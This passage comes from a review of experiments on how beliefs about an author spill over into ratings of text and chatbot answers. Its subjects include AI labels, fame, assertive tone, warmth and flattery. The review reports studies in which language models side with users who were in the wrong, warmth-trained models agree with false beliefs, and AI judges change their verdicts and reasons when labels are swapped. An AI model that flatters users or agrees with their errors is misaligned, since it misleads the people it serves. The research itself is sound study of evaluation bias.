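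An author's fame can also sway expert judges. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested its effect on peer review, in which researchers advise a journal whether to publish a paper. The paper under review was by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to a news report, *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. The team emailed about 3,300 researchers, asking them to review the paper for a finance journal. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name at all.

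More of the invited reviewers agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name. Among those who reviewed it, 23% recommended rejection under Smith's name, 48% with no name and 65% under Inoua's. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's famous name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and Inoua's unknown name raised it by 17. Without the anonymous version, the researchers would have found a 42-point gap between the two names but couldn't have told how much of it was due to Smith's fame and how much to Inoua's obscurity.

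Reviewers who can't recheck every step of a paper have some reason to consider the author's record, just as a rater who can't check an answer can learn a little from its tone. But Smith and Inoua wrote this paper together, so seeing one name rather than the other didn't justify a different verdict. The experiment also concerns status more than character, since reviewers may have thought Smith more able than Inoua without thinking him kinder or more honest.

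The closest evidence about kindness comes from an experiment with candy. In *The Power of Good Intentions* (Gray, 2012), 87 people each received a Tootsie Roll that another participant had supposedly picked for them. Half found a note in the box reading "I picked this just for you. Hope it makes you happy!" The rest found "Whatever. I don't care. I just picked randomly." On 5-point scales, people with the kind note rated the candy sweeter (3.57 against 2.98) and better tasting (3.33 against 2.58). Both differences are large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations. The notes didn't detectably change participants' mood or their ratings of the candy's size.

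The size ratings are notable because size is the one property people could judge by looking. But every box came with a note, so it isn't clear whether the kind note improved the taste or the rude one spoiled it. And if the kind note did make the candy more enjoyable, the higher ratings were accurate reports of enjoyment. A developer measuring how much people enjoy a chatbot's stories might reasonably count such an effect, but one measuring how well the stories are constructed should not.

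Gray's other experiments provide weaker support. In one, 72 participants received electric shocks. They believed that a partner had chosen the shocks out of malice, that the partner had chosen them to win the participant lottery tickets, or that a computer had overridden the partner's choice. Average pain was 4.48 for the malicious shocks, 3.95 for the kind ones and 4.23 for the accidental ones. But participants thought the partner in the accidental condition had their interests at heart at least as much as the kind partner did, so perceived kindness doesn't easily explain why the accidental shocks hurt more than the kind ones. In another experiment, massages felt slightly better when people thought a person, rather than a computer, had chosen them, but the analysis covered only 16 people. The candy result needs a large, direct replication before designers rely on its size.

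### Telling users what a chatbot wants

The experiment in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to changing only what people believe about the author's motives. In it, 310 people tried a mental health chatbot and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that one group first read that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half of each group then talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest talked to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

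In the caring group, 88% of people believed the description they had read, compared with 79% in the neutral group and 44% in the manipulative group. The table gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, among those who used the GPT-3 chatbot.

| Statement about the chatbot | Caring motives | No motives | Manipulative motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| It was effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
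| It was generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |
| It often said things that did not make sense | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

The descriptions produced statistically significant differences in ratings of trust and of how effective the advice was, but not in ratings of general helpfulness or of talking nonsense. Compared with the neutral description, the manipulative one lowered trust by 0.78 points and barely changed the rating of the advice, while the caring one raised both ratings. People may find it easier to stop a suspicion they only half believe from affecting a quality score than to stop a pleasant expectation from doing so.

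With ELIZA, the description made no significant difference to any rating of the chatbot itself. Users rated its advice between 1.09 and 1.26 whichever description they read. These scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that a negative description could hardly lower them, and a positive one couldn't make up for the program's obvious failure to understand its users.

The effect looks much bigger when users are grouped by the motive they ended up believing the GPT-3 chatbot had. Those who thought it was caring rated its advice 4.73, and those who thought it was manipulative rated it 2.13. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. Users who got bad advice might have decided that the chatbot was manipulative, in which case the quality of the output affected the judgment of character rather than the reverse. The smaller differences in the table are therefore more reliable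 estimates of the effect.

Even those are not a clean measure of spillover, because the conversations were live. Users who believed the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly, so the groups were rating different outputs from the same system. Having everyone read the same saved conversation would have avoided the problem.

### Swapping the labels on literary passages

A cleaner test keeps two texts fixed and swaps their labels. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same thirty styles. Then 556 people each compared five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched a style such as Cockney or science fiction.

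Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels, putting Queneau's name on GPT-4's work. Swapping the labels therefore raised the AI's share by 13.7 percentage points and changed which author's passages people chose more often. A reward model fitted to these choices with the formula given earlier would score the AI passages 0.09 below Queneau's on the true labels and 0.47 above them on the false ones.

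The human label, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", named a celebrated author, so some of the shift may be the kind of deference to fame that Huber and colleagues found. Haverals and Martin also tried plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and credited the AI passages to "an award-winning AI." The bias remained, but they ran these checks only with AI models as raters, so fame could still explain part of the human raters' result.

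People seem to have used the labels as a shortcut, since they took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 with them. One exception was a passage that had to avoid the letter "e", a rule anyone can check by looking for the letter. Queneau's version, in translation, never uses it, and GPT-4's uses it nine times. People chose GPT-4's version in 12 of 31 cases when it was labeled correctly, but in only 6 of 33 when it was labeled as Queneau's. With so few people the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that the human label helped.

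Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 AI models, because developers increasingly use models as judges in place of people. The models were much more biased than people, and every one was more biased than the human average. They chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a difference of 34.3 points between the two labeled conditions. They also chose the passage with the nine forbidden letters more often when it was labeled as human, in 23 of 36 cases against 11 of 38 under its true label. GPT-4o Mini even praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'", so a checkable rule doesn't prevent this bias if the judge fails to check it.

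In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages written by themselves and by one another. The shift was 25.8 points across 17,596 judgments. When the labels on a pair were swapped, about a third of the models' choices flipped, and the stated reasons flipped with them. One model admired the Cockney translation under true labels for its "extensive phonetic representation" of the accent, while another called it "nearly incomprehensible" under swapped labels. When a model argued under both labelings about whether a passage followed the rules of its style, the argument switched to favoring the other passage in 30% of pairs, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

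The models wrote their reasons after choosing, so these may be justifications rather than causes of the choice. Haverals and Martin suspect that the bias comes from training on human preferences, which may teach models to defer to people, but they didn't test this. They ran the main comparison between April and June 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. A developer who uses an AI judge can easily check it for this bias by swapping the labels and running the judge again.

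### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

In March 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that telling readers a text was by AI made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems. These early results suggested that readers might object to AI writing only when it is about distinctly human feelings.

Further testing did not support that explanation. The same researchers' *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, covers 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Readers rated creative writing after being told that a person or an AI had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The effect was small compared with the spread of the ratings, at 0.24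 standard deviations according to a summary titled *The authenticity penalty*, but it was negative and significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

In their *Online Appendix*, the researchers report repeated attempts to eliminate the penalty. They replaced the human characters in the stories with animals, aliens or robots. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but in a follow-up with new stories that difference disappeared, and stories about animals did worse than those about people. Switching between poetry and prose, or between first and third person, also had no consistent effect.

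In an experiment with 3,590 participants, the researchers also varied the question, asking some participants to judge a piece on its artistry and others on its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same in both groups, which suggests that telling raters to be objective may not be enough to remove spillover.

Raj and colleagues next tried to improve the supposed author's reputation. Some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, but this had no effect on the penalty. Others learned the AI's name and gender and saw a picture of it. In the first full test, with 864 people, this second treatment increased the penalty on the story's appeal, suggesting that giving an AI a personality backfires. Two repeats with about 900 people each found no such effect.

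Finally, they presented the writing as a collaboration between a person and an AI. One of these experiments used prizewinning stories by human writers, to rule out that readers were reacting to mediocre AI prose. The 1,572 participants marked the stories down by 0.393 points when they wrongly believed that an AI had written them, and by 0.390 when they wrongly believed that a person had used an AI to help.

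Raj and colleagues think the cause is authenticity. Readers found the writing less authentic when they thought AI had produced it, and adjusting for those authenticity ratings reduced the penalty from 0.327 points to 0.034. Such mediation analyses are less conclusive than they look, because the same people gave both ratings and a general bad impression could have lowered both. The results fit this explanation, known as a halo effect. In several of the experiments, the AI label worsened every impression the researchers measured, and adjusting for other impressions, such as how much readers liked the author, also made the penalty disappear.

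The penalty may also affect people's ratings more than their behavior. In an experiment by Martin Abel, 654 people assessed a short story labeled as human or AI work. They rated its content lower under the AI label, but spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it, even the 36% who said they valued human writing more. A developer who collects only ratings would miss this evidence that readers wanted the story just as much.

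### When the author loses marks and the text does not

Some raters judge the author and the content separately. *People Devalue Generative AI's Competence but not Its Advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,308 people in the United States. In three of them, participants judged advice on societal or personal problems. Those who knew that AI had written the advice thought its author less competent, but they did not rate the content lower and were no less willing to share or follow the advice. The other experiment found that good past experiences with AI advice made people more inclined to choose it over advice from human experts.

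A designer would hope for this pattern, in which raters' poor opinion of the author doesn't affect their score for the work. The experiments averaged more than 800 people each, so it would be hard to attribute the pattern to too little data.

*Trusting the Machine* reports a similar separation when the AI is described more favorably. Participants read a science blog post attributed to an AI, whose description made it seem more or less human. Among 270 people, the more human descriptions raised trust in the author but had no direct effect on trust in the post. An experiment in which 144 people first chatted with the supposed author gave the same result. People who trusted the author more also tended to trust the post more, but that could be because a convincing post made its author seem trustworthy.

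These samples were too small to rule out a modest effect on the post. Even if the 270 people had been split into just two equal groups, a difference would have had to be at least about 0.34 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The average penalty in the creative writing experiments was smaller.

Böhm and colleagues asked about the author and the content separately, which may explain their result, since raters who can record their doubts about the author separately may have less reason to mark down the text. But Proksch, Schühle and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship*, used the same measures of the author's competence and the quality of the content and got a different result. Each of their 164 German-speaking participants read six short texts about morality or technology. ChatGPT had written all of them,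 but each was randomly labeled as the work of either ChatGPT or a human.

On texts about morality, the ChatGPT label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.78 points on a 7-point scale and ratings of the content's quality by 0.30. On texts about technology, the estimated drops were about 0.50 and 0.17. Participants were also less willing to submit a text labeled as ChatGPT's for a university course, though students have other reasons to avoid that. Rating the author separately may have kept some of the bias out of the content ratings, since the author's ratings fell more, but the content ratings were still biased.

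### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any single feature.

| Research | Material | Form of rating | Separate rating of the author? | Effect on the rating of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Literary passages | Choice | No | Human label helped |
| Raj and colleagues | Stories and poems | Scores | In some experiments | AI label hurt |
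| Böhm and colleagues | Advice | Scores | Yes | None found |
| Proksch and colleagues | Short informational texts | Scores | Yes | AI label hurt |
| *Trusting the Machine* | Science blog post | Scores | Yes | No direct effect of a more human description |

The penalty for believed AI authorship probably depends on the kind of text. Readers may want a story to come from someone who has lived through something, while advice can be useful whoever gives it. But Proksch and colleagues found a penalty on texts about smartphones and the future of technology, so a simple division between creative and factual writing doesn't fit all the evidence. Raj and colleagues also didn't find that the penalty reliably grew when they made a story more human.

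The evidence seems to better support a narrower claim, that beliefs about the author have least effect on properties people can easily check, such as the size of a candy, a chatbot's lapses into nonsense or a forbidden letter. None of those experiments set out to test this, and the advice that Böhm and colleagues used must have been hard to check too, so ease of checking can't fully explain the results. It does give some hope that beliefs about the author will have little effect on ratings of arithmetic, provided that raters do the arithmetic themselves.

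There is little evidence that labels sway people more when they choose between two texts than when they score one. Haverals and Martin's human participants chose the passage labeled as human about 57% of the time, averaged over true and swapped labels. The creative writing experiments used scores, and the AI label lowered them by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score given under the human label would also be higher than one given under the AI label about 57% of the time. The comparison is rough, partly because some people score everything more harshly than others, which widens the spread. Choices do give less information than scores, however, because a slight lean towards one author and a strong preference for the text can lead to the same choice.

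The studies with conflicting results used the same questions, so having a separate place to rate the author does not explain the conflict. Other features of the experiment by Proksch and colleagues may have made the labels more influential. Every participant saw both labels, which invited comparison, and had to name the supposed author after each text. The researchers excluded 58 people who got any of those six answers wrong, so their results describe readers who were paying close attention to authorship. Their content scale also included "The text is credible," a judgment that reasonably depends on who wrote it. None of these studies tested whether rating the author separately helps, which would require randomly assigning only some raters to do so.

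### AI authorship is not a motive

An AI label changes many beliefs about the writer at once, and only some of them concern character. A reader may assume that the writer made less effort, knows less, has no experience of the subject or is more likely to invent facts. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) disclosed different amounts of AI involvement in six kinds of communication, and their 261 participants generally came to see the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. A lower rating under an AI label might come from any of these beliefs, so it doesn't show that raters gave a lower score because they suspected a bad motive.

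An AI label can even make motives look better. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, described companies that had appointed either an AI or a human executive to make sure they followed ethical rules. Both versions described the work identically and mentioned that executives earned more when profits rose. In an experiment about a bank, 299 participants rated the arrangement 5.24 out of 7 when the AI was in charge and 4.21 when the executive was. They also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36), and a mediation analysis indicated that this lower suspicion accounted for part of the AI's higher rating.

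In an experiment with 601 people, the researchers then changed the suspected motive directly by telling some participants that the AI or executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. This made both look more self-interested, but people still suspected the AI less, at 4.84 against 5.34 for the executive with the same record. Participants were judging a company and whoever enforced its rules, not a piece of writing, so these results don't show how much a suspected motive changes a quality score. They do show that people may trust an AI more than a person when their main worry is greed. Distrust of AI therefore varies with the situation, and a study designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

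The distinction matters most when a developer compares two chatbots. If raters know that both responses came from AI, the usual penalty for AI authorship applies to both and should largely cancel out. Ratings can still differ because of how the two supposed authors come across, such as when a rater trusts one company more than the other or thinks one chatbot is trying to sell something. Of the experiments on AI described here, only the one with the mental health chatbot tested how a stated motive affects ratings of advice, and its outputs changed with the users' behavior. The much larger body of research on human and AI labels doesn't measure how much such differences between two AIs affect ratings.

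## Experiments on confidence, warmth and flattery inside the output

When raters compare two chatbots without labels, they can infer each supposed author's character only from the responses. But changing how confident or friendly a response sounds usually changes its information too. "Revenue is $12,000" suggests a confident author and "Revenue might be closer to $12,000" a modest one, but the user also learns from "might" that the figure could be wrong. A rater who scores the first version higher may want a definite answer, regardless of the character it suggests.

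Most experiments on tone have this problem to some degree, so how much each reveals about spillover depends on what else the researchers changed.

### Confident answers hide their errors

After finding that factual errors had little influence on overall scores, Hosking and colleagues tested whether an assertive tone makes such errors harder to see. They gave several 2023 language models hidden instructions to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively." Another instruction asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for the technical language of an expert. Some outputs had no added instruction. As before, one group of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 outputs and another marked their errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex the writing was.

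The instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models actually made, so the researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

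The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive style, although the researchers had found more errors there than in either of the other two styles. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have picked the assertive style as the most accurate.

The researchers' own figures are rough, because they knew what they were testing and, if they divided their 300 outputs evenly, checked only about 60 in each style. Besides differing in tone, the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Before the researchers excluded refusals, 24% of the cautious outputs were refusals, compared with 3.5% of the outputs with no added instruction. But comparing the two groups of checkers allows for most of these differences, because both groups judged the same kinds of output. The gap between the groups grew from 5 percentage points for cautious outputs to 22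 for assertive ones.

Spillover would explain this if raters took the assertive author for an expert and so trusted the facts. Another possibility is that raters used hedges such as "I'm not sure" to decide which claims to check. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour. At that rate they spent less than three minutes on a pair, too little to look up every claim. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues in which such phrases made people more likely to verify an AI's answer.

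Raters also overlooked repetition in the assertive outputs, marking it in 1.2% of them when the researchers found it in 10.5%. Noticing a repeated sentence doesn't depend on trusting the author, so raters may simply have read assertive text less carefully. Technical language also made repetition harder to notice, but it didn't significantly reduce the number of factual errors crowdworkers reported, so it apparently didn't earn as much trust as assertiveness did.

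Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. That doesn't show which caused the other, since a good answer may give its writer more reason to sound sure. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Meta's Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when raters scored the two equally for quality. Both companies had trained their models on human preferences, but Meta had done so more intensively, repeatedly adjusting its model according to ratings of the model's own new outputs. The researchers suspect that this made Llama 2 more assertive. They call the evidence preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

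### What a hedge tells the reader

More recent work suggests that greater confidence isn't always more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions, then judge them again after reading an AI's response. Each participant saw responses with low, medium and high confidence, some brief and others detailed, with more facts, statistics and citations. Participants recorded their beliefs on a slider from 0% to 100% and couldn't leave it at the midpoint.

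Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, partly because they had misunderstood which side it was on, and this happened more when the AI sounded unsure. Heavy hedging can therefore lower the quality of a response by making it harder to understand.

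The experiment measured belief, so it can't show whether confidence also raises quality scores. People *should* change their beliefs less when an AI says it might be wrong. For the same reason, a designer can't treat every penalty for hedging as spillover. A hedge makes a correct answer less useful but a wrong answer less harmful. If revenue is $12,000, raters can reasonably mark down "Revenue might be $12,000" because the user needed a firm figure. But if they prefer a confident "$21,000" to a hesitant one, they are rewarding the more dangerous mistake.

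### Wrong answers, short answers and bad grammar

Raters can also be too forgiving of errors when nobody has altered the text's confidence. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

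This could be spillover, because bad grammar suggests a careless author and a very short answer suggests a lazy one. But both are also flaws in the answer itself, since bad grammar can make it unclear and a short answer may be incomplete. They are also easier to notice than many factual errors.

Text can also seem true without the reader forming any view of its author. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, review psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process, such as those that are repeated or spoken in a familiar accent. They describe the confusion of fluency with truth as a halo effect, though the reader need only have the impression that the text reads well, not that its writer is careful or honest. This confusion matters beyond chatbot ratings, because 9 of the 19 papers they sampled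 from leading medical journals used rating scales based on perception to judge whether AI answers were factually correct and complete.

Wu and Aji tried to fix the problem by replacing the single verdict with separate judgments on several dimensions and ranking the systems on each. This significantly improved the evaluations by language models, particularly of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those by crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about grammar, they should have penalized the errors when asked about accuracy separately. The separate question didn't help much, which suggests that they had missed many of the errors. The result fits spillover, but ordinary inattention to facts and the appeal of fluent text explain it just as well.

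### People rate an AI higher when it takes their side

Sycophancy is a harder case because a sycophantic answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied it in personal advice, where an AI can flatter people by approving of what they did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

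The first experiment in the 2025 version used four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all four, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each of the 804 participants imagined being the writer of one post and read an AI response to it. Some read GPT-4o's original response, and others read a version in a similar style that used the Reddit users' arguments to tell them they were in the wrong.

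In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher average ratings were when the AI took the user's side.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
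| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in the AI's capability and reliability | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in the AI's honesty and good intentions | 6% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% | 13% |

The effect on quality ratings in the real disputes was about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the width of its confidence interval. That is somewhat larger than the average penalty for an AI label in the creative writing experiments.

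We can't attribute the whole difference to spillover, because Cheng and colleagues changed the verdict, which is the main content of advice about a dispute. Participants who believed they had behaved well would think a response that agreed with them was better, whatever they thought of its author. In the real disputes, some of them may have been right. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, and a chatbot instructed to find fault would sometimes have done so unfairly.

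The experiments also had no neutral chatbot as a baseline, like the unsigned paper in the peer-review experiment, so the 9% could reflect a reward for flattery, a penalty for criticism, or both. They do show that people who ask for advice give higher quality ratings to an AI that sides with them. Such an AI also left people more certain they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Developers would have reason to worry about this even if character had nothing to do with it.

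Flattery can improve ratings of an AI's character too, so asking about character separately wouldn't necessarily expose it. The sycophantic AI scored higher on the scale for trust in the AI's honesty and good intentions, which included whether it was truthful and genuine and had integrity. Participants also described the AI as objective or fair about as often whether or not it had flattered them.

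### Friendliness without a change of verdict

The experiment with imagined disputes comes closer to isolating spillover in another respect, because its crossed design let participants read either verdict in either a machine-like or a friendly tone. For the friendly versions, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each response in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you," while keeping the content the same.

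A friendly tone changed how much participants trusted the AI, but the researchers report no significant effect on ratings of the response's quality or on how far participants thought they were in the right. When the response told participants they were in the wrong, friendliness raised trust in the AI's honesty and good intentions by 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 7. When it took their side, the regression coefficients imply that friendliness lowered that trust by about 0.2 points, perhaps because agreement sounds more like flattery in a friendly tone.

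The cue changed the implied character without detectably changing quality ratings, as a designer would hope, but warmth may still have some effect on those ratings. With about 400 people reading each tone, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, which could still decide a close comparison between two chatbots. Participants also gave only one overall quality rating, so the experiment can't show whether a friendly tone would lead them to overlook a mistake in arithmetic.

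Training a chatbot to be warmer is riskier than making a single answer warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. By this definition, warmth is part of implied character. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, and trained five models on the results. They tested the trained models on questions with known answers, on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories.

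The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Training in general doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. A loss of ability isn't the cause either, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on one test.

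The rewriting may have changed more than tone, however. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail, but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance, according to the instructions printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). Reassurance can add information, because "you're on the right track" is a claim about the user's plan. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 warm rewrites, but even a rewrite that keeps every fact may be more approving than the original.

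Ibrahim and colleagues counted the models' mistakes rather than asking people to rate the answers, so their work isn't evidence of spillover. It still matters to designers, because if warmer models are less accurate, a rater who gives warm answers the benefit of the doubt will be wrong more often than one who ignores warmth. An experimenter who compares a warm chatbot with a cold one also can't assume that only the tone differs. In two of the models, instructing the chatbot to be warm, without extra training, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

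### Which traits win comparisons

Controlled experiments show what a cue can do, but not how much it matters in the ratings that developers actually collect. For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a tool to look for patterns in existing preference comparisons. An AI model reads each pair of responses and marks which one shows more of a trait, such as friendliness. The tool then checks how often the human raters chose that response. Its main measure, called strength, amounts to:

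strength = (times raters chose the response with more of the trait − times they chose the other) / all comparisons

If the two responses differ in confidence in half of all comparisons, and raters pick the more confident one in 60% of those, the strength is 0.10.

Findeis and colleagues applied the tool to three collections of human ratings. The Chatbot Arena collection comes from a public website where users chat with two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In MultiPref, paid experts and non-experts judged responses to prompts from earlier collections. PRISM contains conversations on controversial and value-laden subjects, rated by people from varied backgrounds.

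| The response... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| seems more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| has a friendlier tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| is more empathetic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
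| compliments the user's question | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| agrees more with the user | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| agrees even when the user is wrong | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Length and formatting were generally more strongly linked to raters' choices than the cues that most obviously suggest character. Confident replies tended to win in all three collections, while friendliness made little difference in Chatbot Arena and more in the other two. Compliments did better in MultiPref, where raters judged replies to other people's prompts, than in Chatbot Arena, where users judged replies to their own, even though compliments might be expected to work best on the person receiving them.

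Raters could strongly prefer sycophantic responses despite the low strength figures for sycophancy, because strength also depends on how often a trait comes up. In Chatbot Arena, one response was noticeably more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 comparisons. Raters chose the more offensive one in about 61 of those 70, but the strength was 0.005. Agreement with a user's mistake can only occur when the user makes one, so even a strong preference for it could produce a figure as low as 0.02.

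These are correlations, as Findeis and colleagues point out. Friendlier responses may also be longer, and confident ones may be right more often. Raters chose the response they preferred overall, so they could count friendliness in its favor. The table doesn't demonstrate spillover, but it helps a designer decide which cues to test.

The AI model's labels are also imperfect. On a sample that two of the researchers labeled by hand, its labels matched theirs 95% of the time for which response was more verbose, but only 64% of the time for which was more factually correct. It tended to rate longer, better formatted and more confident responses as more correct, so its labels may also have an illusory halo. The apparent preference for correct answers in the table may therefore partly be a preference for answers that look correct.

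Character traits can be just as hard to label. The two researchers agreed on which response was more confident only 67% of the time. When Findeis and colleagues compared newer chatbots with GPT-4o, a Gemini model rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while a Claude model rated it less polite (−0.22). A designer who uses an AI model to measure character cues should at least try a second model from a different company.

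Style influenced experts less than non-experts, but it still influenced them. In MultiPref, the strength for verbosity was about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the same responses. Experts may have had better reasons for some of their choices or been less impressed by length.

Developers can change these traits a great deal. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a separate experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two and found a strength of 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for enthusiasm, so the Arena version was wordier and more enthusiastic in nearly every pair of answers. In the 2024 Arena data, users clearly preferred longer answers but only slightly preferred enthusiastic ones (0.03). The extra length therefore probably won more votes than the extra enthusiasm.

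### What to expect from each cue

No experiment described here changed the implied character, kept the content completely fixed, and asked raters only about accuracy. The findings on confidence come closest to showing spillover, because the researchers' own checks make it unlikely that the assertive answers were more accurate. The other findings are at most consistent with spillover, and friendliness had no detectable effect on quality in the one experiment that separated it from agreement.

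| Cue | What else changed | Evidence of spillover | What a designer should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims | Strong, though hedges may also prompt checking | Raters will miss more factual errors in assertive answers |
| Technical language | The number of actual errors may have changed | None found for factual errors | Little extra trust in the facts, but less notice of repetition |
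| Bad grammar or a very short answer | Clarity and completeness | Fits, but so does attention to surface form | Raters may punish these more than factual errors |
| Agreement with the user | The verdict itself | Fits, but so does ordinary disagreement with the verdict | Higher scores for both quality and honesty when users judge advice about themselves |
| Friendly tone | Little, when researchers rewrote fixed answers | None detected in quality ratings | More trust in a critical response's author, and possibly a small effect on quality |
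| Length and formatting | Often the amount of information | Not tested | A stronger link with overall preference than most character cues, so comparisons of tone need responses of similar length and layout |

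## Preparing the outputs that raters see

A designer can remove some character cues before raters see the responses. The easiest step is to hide which system wrote each response. A more drastic step is to rewrite the response in a neutral tone or list its claims so that raters can check them separately. Those changes can also alter quality, so the designer has to make sure they preserve the content.

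### Hiding the source

Researchers should remove source labels first, because Haverals and Martin changed which passages readers preferred just by swapping the labels. Names also appear inside responses, as when a chatbot introduces itself or mentions the company that made it.

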